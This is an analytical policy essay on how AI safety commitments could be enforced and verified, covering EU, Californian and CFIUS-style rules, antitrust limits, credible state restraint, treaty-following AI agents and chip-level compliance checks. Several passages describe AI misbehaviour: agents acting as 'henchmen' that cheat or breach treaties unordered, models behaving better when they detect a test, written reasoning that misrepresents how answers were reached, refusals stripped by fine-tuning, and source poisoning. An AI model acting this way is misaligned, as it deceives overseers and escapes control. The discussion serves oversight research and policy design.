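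Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the escalating powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate the model itself, and finally require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

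The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, and that the powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. If, during formal talks about a systemic risk, a provider offers to take particular safety measures, Article 93 lets the Commission make that offer binding. The Commission could perhaps use this to hold a company to a promised delay, if the delay was meant to reduce such a risk.

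The European Commission has so far preferred to enforce the AI Act through dialogue. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and says that in this respect "nothing changes in August". It doesn't appear to have fined any provider under Article 101 yet. Its investigation of the social network X over the chatbot Grok, opened in January 2026, falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Starting with dialogue is reasonable when the rules are new and the companies know their models best, but competitors can't see what a company admits or agrees to fix in these talks.

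The Act also sets no limit on training, so a company that manages the risks well enough can train as large a model as it likes. If the Commission orders a model off the European market, the company may still be able to use it in its American laboratories to develop the next one.

### How California makes a company keep its own promise

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The text in AGORA applies this duty to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later training counts towards the computing threshold, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages.

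The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from its own use of the model. If the framework states that staff will not use a new model until its weights are protected by a certain level of security, the company now has a legal duty to keep that promise, even though no legislator wrote it. Before the law, the promise was voluntary, and breaking it had no consequence except perhaps some damage to the company's reputation.

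Morrison Foerster (2025) list four kinds of breach: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Latham & Watkins add that whistleblowers can sue a company that violates their rights, but competitors have no similar right to sue.

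SB 53 lets a developer choose most of the content of its safety framework, so the law can cover very different companies without telling each one how to build a model. But a company that promises less has fewer obligations that can be enforced. It can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require notice before the change, so a rival may find out only afterwards. The law also doesn't cover every safety promise. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary document.

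Late amendments made the final law weaker than earlier drafts. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. Stolen model weights count as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury, but a developer that has slowed down would want to know about such a theft much earlier.

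New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. It also raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, in which an outside party checks whether a company follows its own framework. California only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

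### Agreements between a government and one company

A government can also negotiate terms with a single company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this when a foreign investment in an American business poses a security risk. It can make its approval conditional on the companies signing a mitigation agreement, which might require them to keep Americans' data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, and accept an outside auditor.

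Before accepting such an agreement, the committee must consider whether its terms are likely to be effective, whether someone can verify compliance, and whether the government can monitor and enforce them. A promise to "maintain robust security for model weights" would probably fail all three tests. A better version would limit the weights to computers in two named buildings, require a log of every copy, let an auditor inspect the log on 48 hours' notice, and require the company to report any unlogged copy within a day. An auditor could check each of these terms without deciding what "robust" means.

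For agreements made since 26 December 2024, the maximum penalty for each violation is the highest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's stake in the American business. If a company deliberately breaks an important term and no other remedy is adequate, CFIUS can reopen its review, and the president can ultimately order the foreign investor to sell. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for breaking an agreement it signed in 2018. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and had not promptly reported some of that access.

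Companies accept CFIUS's terms because they want permission for a deal. An American AI developer with no foreign investor doesn't need that permission. To get a similar agreement on AI safety, the government would have to offer something else, such as a contract, or Congress would have to require a licence for the largest training runs. The government could also enforce an agreement less strictly against a company that it relies on for military work. Other developers might never know, because CFIUS agreements are normally confidential.

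### If a rival breaks its commitment

Suppose two developers have each committed not to use a new model internally until its weights are secure. One spends four months on the security work, while the other skips it and starts using its model immediately. In this example, each instrument in the table applies to both developers, and all except the treaty require the security work.

| Instrument | Who can act | How fast | What the developer that waited can do |
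|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, once in force | Other governments, through negotiation | No deadline | Ask its own government to raise the matter |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | No fixed deadline, and dialogue usually comes first | Send evidence, or make a formal complaint if it builds products on the rival's model |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | As long as a lawsuit takes | Send evidence, but not sue for the penalty |
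| Agreement like those of CFIUS | The government agencies that signed it | Days if the terms allow, but about three years in T-Mobile's case | Send evidence, if it knows the terms |

None of these gives the developer that waited a right to stop its rival. The treaty is the weakest, since its exclusions might exempt all of the rival's conduct. A CFIUS-style agreement could be the fastest, because its terms can include inspections and deadlines that a general law leaves out.

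The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the four-month head start is worth €200 million to a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach. The maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, so the expected penalty is €300 million and the breach is unprofitable. If the Commission imposes only a third of the maximum, the expected penalty falls to €100 million and the breach is profitable. Under SB 53, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $500,000, far less than the head start is worth.

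The developer could try to sue under another law, such as the Lanham Act in the United States, which lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising has harmed it. This might work if the rival had told customers that its weights were secure when they were not. It is less likely to help with a broken promise about internal use, which probably isn't advertising and may have been sincere when made.

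Legislators could give competitors a larger role in enforcement. The American Clean Air Act lets private parties sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. The court can order the polluter to comply, and penalties normally go to the government, which reduces the incentive to sue for money. An AI law could do the same with a shorter notice period. Some developers would use it to harass their rivals, so the court would need to be able to dismiss weak cases quickly. But a developer that had kept its commitments could sue a rival that had not, without waiting for a regulator to act.

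### Can rivals bind one another to slow down?

Competition law may prevent the leading AI companies from enforcing a contract with each other to stop work on a set date, even if they agree on damages for a breach. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. The EU's rules specifically mention agreements that "limit or control" technical development, and make a prohibited agreement void. A developer that stopped work under such a contract could find that no court would enforce it against the others. In the United States, that developer could face criminal charges, or private lawsuits for three times the damage it caused.

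Authorities have acted against companies that agreed to slow technology down. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI companies would have a better motive for slowing down, but good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

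Companies can usually cooperate on safety by developing a common test for dangerous capabilities or sharing information about security flaws, provided they don't use their meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. The EU also exempts some agreements from its competition rules if they benefit consumers, the restriction is necessary for those benefits, and enough competition remains. A short joint delay to fix a specific danger might qualify. A promise not to train larger models for three years would be much harder to defend, and a contract that let rivals suspend one another's models would also carry a serious legal risk.

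The president's approval does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that government officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to raise petrol prices. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not by itself make it safe for the other signatories to add a joint slowdown.

Congress could require AI companies to slow development, and American law protects competitors that lobby together for such a rule. A narrower option is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Officials used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate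 supplies of medical equipment. To use it for AI, they would have to argue that slowing development served national defence. The companies would still need to satisfy European competition law, and no Chinese developer would have to join.

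## What makes a powerful state's promise of restraint believable?

A government can fine a company that breaks an AI law or order its model off the market, but nobody could do the same to a state whose AI had made it far stronger than all the others. If that state promised not to attack or coerce countries that had stopped short of building such AI, those countries would have to judge whether the state would still want to keep its promise later, and whether anything could stop it from breaking that promise.

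In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this promise using the example of the United States. They think the US might develop AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental work well before any other country does. This could give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They call it "trampling" when a state uses this advantage to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expected to be trampled might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

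Restraint in this sense means choosing not to pose such a threat, even with AI that would make it easy. A ceiling on AI training is a different promise, because a state that keeps it never develops AI that capable. But a country that gave up its own frontier AI in return for access to American models would also depend on American restraint.

### Power grows and leaders change

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making the promise believable, one of which they call the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter the United States today must still deter it after AI has made it much stronger. Suppose breaking its promise would cost the United States $100 billion, about 0.3% of its current annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same loss would be about 0.03%.

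Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* explains how a shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value and leave each with 40% on average. One of them is growing stronger and will soon be able to take 80%. It would be willing to promise its rival 45% permanently, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to leave its rival more than 20%. The rival can foresee this, so it may fight now, while it can still expect 40%.

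The other obstacle is the type shift problem. In theories of signalling, a state's "type" is its hidden preferences, in this case how much it would want to trample others. A state's type can change, because leaders leave office and those who stay may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Boris Yeltsin signed Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and his successor, Vladimir Putin, broke it. The standard models leave out such changes because they assume that a state's type is fixed.

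A good record of keeping promises doesn't fully solve either problem. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that if the stakes rise over time, most parties will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. Twenty years of keeping trade agreements is therefore only weak evidence of how a state would behave once it had a decisive advantage.

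### Four kinds of costly signal

Promises are easy to make, so a state may have to signal its sincerity by accepting a loss. A 1997 article by James Fearon strongly influenced the theory of such signals. It examined how a state can show that it is willing to fight, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money immediately and also makes the state better prepared for war. In 2021 Kai Quek distinguished four kinds of signal by when the state bears the loss and whether its later conduct changes that loss. Patell and Guest apply the same four kinds to a state that wants to show it will not attack.

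| Signal | When the state pays | AI example | How the power shift weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty | The damage to its reputation may be small compared with the gains from dominance |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI models respect sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too, because it expects to gain far more later |
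| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government keeps paying researchers to make each new model do so | The same as for sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | The government places AI chips abroad, where the host can destroy them | The chips may be worth too little to matter |

A change in what a state wants weakens all four kinds of costly signal, but it weakens sunk and installment costs most, because they show at best what the present leaders want and do nothing to restrain the next ones.

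Tying hands usually depends on an audience that will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment on East Asia which found that the threat of such punishment can make assurances credible, but they doubt it would be enough here. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits. Other governments could refuse to cooperate next time, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Breaking its promise would still leave it ruling over hostile countries when it could simply have grown richer than them, but that probably wouldn't be enough to deter it.

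### The promise in numbers

The paper's appendices contain a small model of tying hands. In it, State A will soon gain a decisive advantage, and State B must decide whether to attack before that happens. The model uses only algebra, so the numbers here are invented.

- A war now costs each side 20.
- If A tramples B later, B loses 100. An aggressive A gains 50 from this, while a restrained A gains nothing.
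- If A has promised restraint and breaks its promise, it also pays a penalty.
- If neither attacks, both get 0.

Suppose the penalty is 30. An aggressive A would still gain 20 by trampling B (50 − 30), so it would break its promise. If B knew A was aggressive, it would rather lose 20 in a war now than 100 later. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would lose 10 by trampling B, so it keeps its promise and B has no reason to attack. The promise works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling B.

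B still doesn't learn whether A is restrained or aggressive, because either kind of state would promise restraint to avoid a war. The penalty protects B by making aggression unprofitable for A. In the simplest form of the power shift, AI raises A's gain from dominance from 50 to 500, so a penalty of 60 no longer deters aggression.

The same numbers show why sunk costs fail. Suppose B will attack unless A first spends money it can't recover. A restrained A would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would spend up to 70, because it would avoid a war costing 20 and later gain 50. An aggressive state will pay any amount that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the payment.

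To model the type shift, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. B expects to lose 100 if this happens and 20 if it goes to war now, so it refrains from war only if it thinks the chance of a shift is 20% or less. They apply this result to tying hands too, which seems too quick. A penalty of 60 deters a state that would gain 50 from dominance, so it would also deter a restrained state that came to value dominance at 50. B still has to worry about leaders who value dominance more, say at 80, and about leaders who can cancel the penalty.

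### Taking the option away

If a state made itself unable to attack, it would not need to find a large enough penalty for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might allow these capabilities but guarantee that the systems would refuse to use them, even if the president ordered it. If rivals were sure of such a guarantee, they would not worry about a change of president.

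It is hard to assure rivals that a US model will refuse prohibited requests. Developers still can't make models refuse reliably, and users often find ways round the restrictions. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals with a little extra training. A rival would therefore need evidence that the original model refuses, that nobody has altered it since, and that the United States has no other powerful models in secret data centres.

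A model that refuses to design weapons might still help invent a new material or a better guidance system, which American engineers could put in a weapon. Preventing this might mean banning the model from much useful science.

AI systems also help build their successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from one generation to the next. A model could refuse to help develop any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider this technically very hard and dangerous, because developers may need to change a model's goals if those goals turn out to be harmful. Someone could also use a method for permanently locking in respect for sovereignty to lock in a dictator's orders.

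### What the United States could do now

Since none of these signals is likely to be enough alone, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that don't need a technical breakthrough. One is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. A specification could cite the UN Charter, in which the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty. If the specification is public, other states would see if the rule were later removed, which would warn them. But a military version of the model might have a different specification that rivals never see.

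Hardware limits would be harder to undo. Devices on AI chips might prevent a model from gaining particular dangerous capabilities while leaving it useful for other work. But this technology could take several years to develop, and it would not solve the problem of inventions that look harmless but may not be.

The government could also limit access to versions of its models that lack the sovereignty rule, audit every removal of that rule, and require a public process before anyone changes it. An official who wanted to misuse a model would then need more people to cooperate, any of whom might object. These obstacles are small, and a determined president could probably overcome them.

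Appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting sovereignty would also help a little, but only if foreign governments know that record. It does least to address the risk that the state's intentions will change as it gains power, because these leaders will leave office and nobody knows how they would behave with so much power.

Congress could make it harder for one person to order an attack. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does this must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply.

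Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. They warn that old definitions might not cover an AI attack. For example, a 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a cyberattack by AI agents might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

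The rules on covert action also have loopholes. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or tell nobody in advance and explain later "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed number of days.

A law has an advantage over a speech because it still applies after the president who signed it leaves office. But a later Congress can repeal it, and members might not object to an attack they thought would make the United States permanently safe.

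Some measures meant to reassure rivals could make them more nervous. The US Defense Department keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs and tells only a handful of members of Congress about some of them. It could promise to report more widely on any weapon that AI helped to invent. A foreign government might find that reassuring, or it might conclude that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

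Diplomacy is the easiest measure to take, but it is the weakest evidence of restraint. Regular meetings still let other governments notice if American aims are changing, and let American officials find out whether anyone believes their promise. Without such meetings, the officials might not learn that a rival doubted the promise until that rival was preparing to attack.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

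Patell and Guest also describe three stronger mechanisms, which they admit are speculative and far outside what American officials would accept today.

One way to make a promise of restraint believable is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. In the model, a deposit of 60 would deter a state that could gain 50 from dominance. But if the third party returned the deposit in 2035, the United States could attack in 2036. Patell and Guest therefore like the idea of keeping a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

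The deposit might still be too small, because chips that are valuable today could be trivial to a country with far better AI. It might have to grow with the economy. The United States might also take the chips back by force. If the host planned to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, American forces would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder. Escrow also partly replaces the American promise with the host's promise to punish the strongest country in the world. That promise is doubtful too, because the host might well decide to leave the chips alone.

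In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons with built-in limits on attacking. A shield might be able to fire only after detecting an enemy attack, so its owner could not use it to strike first. For this to reassure anyone, a large part of the American arsenal would have to work this way, and rivals would have to be able to check that nobody had removed the limits or built ordinary weapons as well.

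The shield would also have to be very hard to fool. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. Each side would have reason to push for test conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler rule might avoid some of these problems. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its location, not determine who started a war.

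With automatic degradation, the United States would damage its own assets if it struck first. For example, a switch could cut the power to its main military data centres when sensors detected an American attack. The main danger is a false alarm. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 33%. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a similar warning about nuclear weapons, where unusual weather and other surprises have brought automatic warning systems close to causing a launch. An enemy might also trigger the switch deliberately. Letting people cancel the penalty would make accidents less likely, but the United States might then cancel a penalty it deserved.

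The owner of a simple device can also work around it. The United States could build new data centres that the switch didn't control. It might be possible to extend the penalty to cover new data centres, but someone would first have to find them.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may soon use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for much of their military, intelligence and economic work. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose designing these agents to obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, such an agent would refuse an officer's order to shut one down.

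The proposal responds to the danger of what the paper calls AI "henchmen", agents that serve their government loyally but ignore the law. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, tell a journalist or worry about going to prison. An AI henchman would have no such reason to hesitate. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did. A henchman might even breach a treaty without an order if it judged that doing so would help its government. Other countries could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and would probably assume that the government had. So even a government that meant to keep a treaty would struggle to prove it.

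One way to build a treaty-following agent is to have it reason in writing before it acts. It would look for treaty clauses that might apply, consider what they could mean, and consult other sources, such as a tribunal's rulings, if the text was unclear. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk exceeded a level the parties had agreed on.

AI agents that refuse to break a treaty could make a state's promise more believable, since a new president who wanted to abandon the treaty would inherit them. Foreign inspectors might also need to see less of what the government told its agents to do. But the new president could order engineers to retrain or replace the agents. The essay on commitment between AI systems argues more generally that appointing a reliable delegate only helps if others can see that the appointment is binding.

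Verification is therefore the main weakness. Other parties would need to know that all of a government's AI agents were treaty-following, that they stayed that way after each update, and that no hidden data centre was running different ones. Even the agents' written reasoning is unreliable evidence, because a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Some models also behave better when they detect a test.

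Each government would probably want its AI agents to choose whichever defensible reading of a treaty suited it best, so American and Chinese agents could follow the same treaty differently. Someone could also try to corrupt the sources that agents consult. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, a group of websites that was producing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. A government might similarly spread false reports about how countries had applied a treaty to change how agents interpret it.

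An AI agent might decide that a treaty doesn't apply to it because treaties bind only states. Several agents might also each act lawfully but together breach the treaty. The parties could address some of these problems by naming the agents in the treaty, keeping an authenticated record of how the agents applied it, and giving a human tribunal the final say on its meaning.

Legal reasoning may be the easier part. At the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that current agents are too unreliable for the job. If agents improve, they will probably be most useful for duties that other parties can easily observe, such as a regular transfer of technology, and less useful for duties such as not attacking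 a power grid, where the victim might never find out whose agents were responsible.

### Is restraint a concession?

Some Americans would object that their country should not reassure its adversaries at all. Patell and Guest reply that the purpose of reassurance is to protect the United States, because a war with a country of similar strength would do it extreme harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for a better chance of winning a nuclear war. This argument is persuasive for measures that require little sacrifice. It is less persuasive for mechanisms that would let another country destroy American chips or disable American weapons, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that the United States should accept these. They also worry that once a state shows it can bind itself, rivals may demand promises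 that go well beyond respect for sovereignty.

Promises from the American government matter even though companies are building the country's powerful AI, because the government can buy what they make and rivals may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human, as a sign of American state power.

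Perhaps no state will ever gain a decisive advantage, because nuclear retaliation would be so hard to rule out. Patell and Guest agree that whether a state could gain one is uncertain, but point out that a rival may act on its fears even if they are mistaken.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that even a frightened rival would start a war. Politicians without direct experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the other side's programme, and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. A serious AI attack could quickly change politicians' minds, but that risk would remain.

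### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage. But they expect rivals to be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. In that case, the measures only have to reduce the total risk enough to make war look like a bad choice.

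In the earlier example, B attacks only if it thinks its chance of losing 100 is above 20%. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A would then get one, and a 60% chance that A would then use it against B. The total risk is about 25%, so B attacks. If A's measures reduce the chance that A would use the advantage from 60% to 45%, the total risk falls to about 19% and B holds back. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, the measures would have to reduce the chance of its use to 20%.

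The promise may not need to last forever either. B might expect to catch up or find some other source of strength within ten years, in which case it would need to trust A only for that long. And if B would lose 50 in a war with a nuclear-armed A, it would accept a risk of up to 50%, so it might not attack even without any reassurance.

A state deciding whether to accept a ceiling on its own AI needs more reassurance than this, because it can refuse without starting a war. Suppose refusing means a loss of only 5 and protects it fully, while accepting risks a loss of 100. The state should then accept only if the chance of the larger loss is 5% or less, so a 19% chance is far too high. In practice, refusing would rarely remove the whole danger, so the state might tolerate somewhat more risk.

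American restraint alone is unlikely to bring the risk down that far. But if the ceiling also applied to the United States, and reliable checks cut its chance of gaining the advantage from 70% to 15%, the total risk would be about 4% (60% × 15% × 45%). A believable promise of restraint would still help, because without it the last figure would be 60% and the total risk slightly above 5%.

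## How can compliance be checked without revealing secrets?

A ceiling on American AI protects other countries only if they can tell whether the United States is keeping to it. Inspectors with full access to American data centres would soon find out, but they would also see model weights, training methods and military uses, so no government is likely to grant that access.

### Why inspection can threaten security

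Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the conflict between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control. If no amount of monitoring can prove compliance without endangering the monitored state, the two sides keep arming even though a deal would save them money. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which introduces a talk by Vaynman, the information used to prove compliance may also reveal other capabilities or targets. For example, an adversary could use a list of a country's AI data centres to choose sites to bomb.

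Checking compliance without revealing secrets is harder for AI than for uranium. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which helps distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that computations leave no physical trace, so a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer homework questions. An inspector therefore needs a record of what the chip did, and that record contains the secrets. Nuclear inspectors also decide how often to visit based on breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. AI improves too unpredictably to estimate an equivalent time with much confidence, which is a reason to monitor continuously.

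Civilian uses also make it harder to check compliance without revealing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian technology. An AI data centre may serve both hospitals and an army, so inspectors checking the army's work could also learn about the hospitals' work.

Rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspection. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. States that already had an informal understanding then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China probably belong in the second group, at least on AI.

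Most technical proposals are designed to avoid the conflict between verification and secrecy by having a machine examine the secrets and release only the result of the check. How well this works depends on the stage of the inspection.

### Declaring and counting the chips

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each begins by declaring its AI data centres, the type and number of chips in each, and the training runs it plans. These declarations require no new equipment and give inspectors specific claims to check, though they don't prove compliance by themselves. A government that leaves out a site breaks the agreement even if it never trains a model there. The other side learns where the data centres are and how much computing power the country has, but nothing about its models.

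The agreement may have to cover fairly small sites, even though the parties might want to exempt them to spare universities and minor companies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together train a large model, and a cheating government would have good reason to split its training this way.

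Inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. The inspectors can also compare the declared totals with factory records, since very few companies make advanced AI chips. If the factories have delivered five million chips and the two countries can account for only 4.7 million, someone has to explain the other 300,000. Inspectors can use these checks to confirm that the declared chips exist and stay where they are without seeing what they are computing.

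A chip could also prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. This would replace many visits and might reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and chips probably need better protection against tampering before a rival government could rely on that key.

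Inspectors can also use the count to work out how much computing they have to account for. Suppose a country declares a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training one model up to the ceiling would take about 29 million chip-days, or 8% of what those chips can do in a year. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than 92% of the year, the remaining time is too short for a secret run of that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues, calls this approach compute accounting. The margin is much smaller if the country has declared a run at 95% of the ceiling, because the extra computing needed to push that run past the ceiling is about 0.4% of the year's capacity.

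### Recording what the chips did

To account for how the chips were used, inspectors need a record that the operator can't rewrite later. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes attaching devices called network taps to the cables that connect AI servers to the outside. A tap copies the traffic and converts each batch into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data in case the inspectors ask about it.

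The operator therefore commits to a record before it knows which parts the inspectors will question. At this stage, the hashes prove only that the data existed at a certain time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would do the same job.

The operator might fear that the inspectors' tap was secretly sending out more than hashes. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy of everything the tap transmits, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that they match. The operator also resends the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing of the pulses. Another splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the inspectors' device, to show that the operator changed nothing else. Cankaya believes that engineers could build the system from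 parts already on sale, but is still inviting corrections to the draft.

Sensors can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's records. A chip draws electricity in different patterns when it trains a model and when it answers users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current differed from them. On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, some about five seconds long, among permitted work. The program detected all 188 complete episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

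The result is encouraging, but the test used a single chip and a very small model, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during that work, which made the fault obvious. If the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

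Kimpson also summarises two tests from 2026 whose detectors learned from examples of forbidden work. They identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but caught less than half of it when it was disguised in some ways they had not seen before. In one study, an additional check raised detection to at least 98%.

A sensor of this kind could show that a data centre declared for answering questions is not training models, but not that a permitted training run stayed below 10²⁷ operations, because inspectors would also need to know the run's size.

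### Repeating some of the work

The inspectors next choose some of the recorded work at random and ask the operator to prove what it was. For part of a training run, the operator supplies the starting weights, the training data and the code. A computer checks these against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the final weights with the ones the operator recorded. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so the weights may not match exactly even if the operator is honest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes how customers could check an AI provider's work, deals with this by accepting differences within a set tolerance.

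A match proves that this part of the declared work was genuine. But the computer that repeats the work has access to the operator's most valuable secrets, and neither government would trust a machine supplied by the other. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) attributes the idea of a neutral group of computers that both sides trust to an earlier proposal by Shavit. It rates the checking of training records from sampled chips as "requires R&D".

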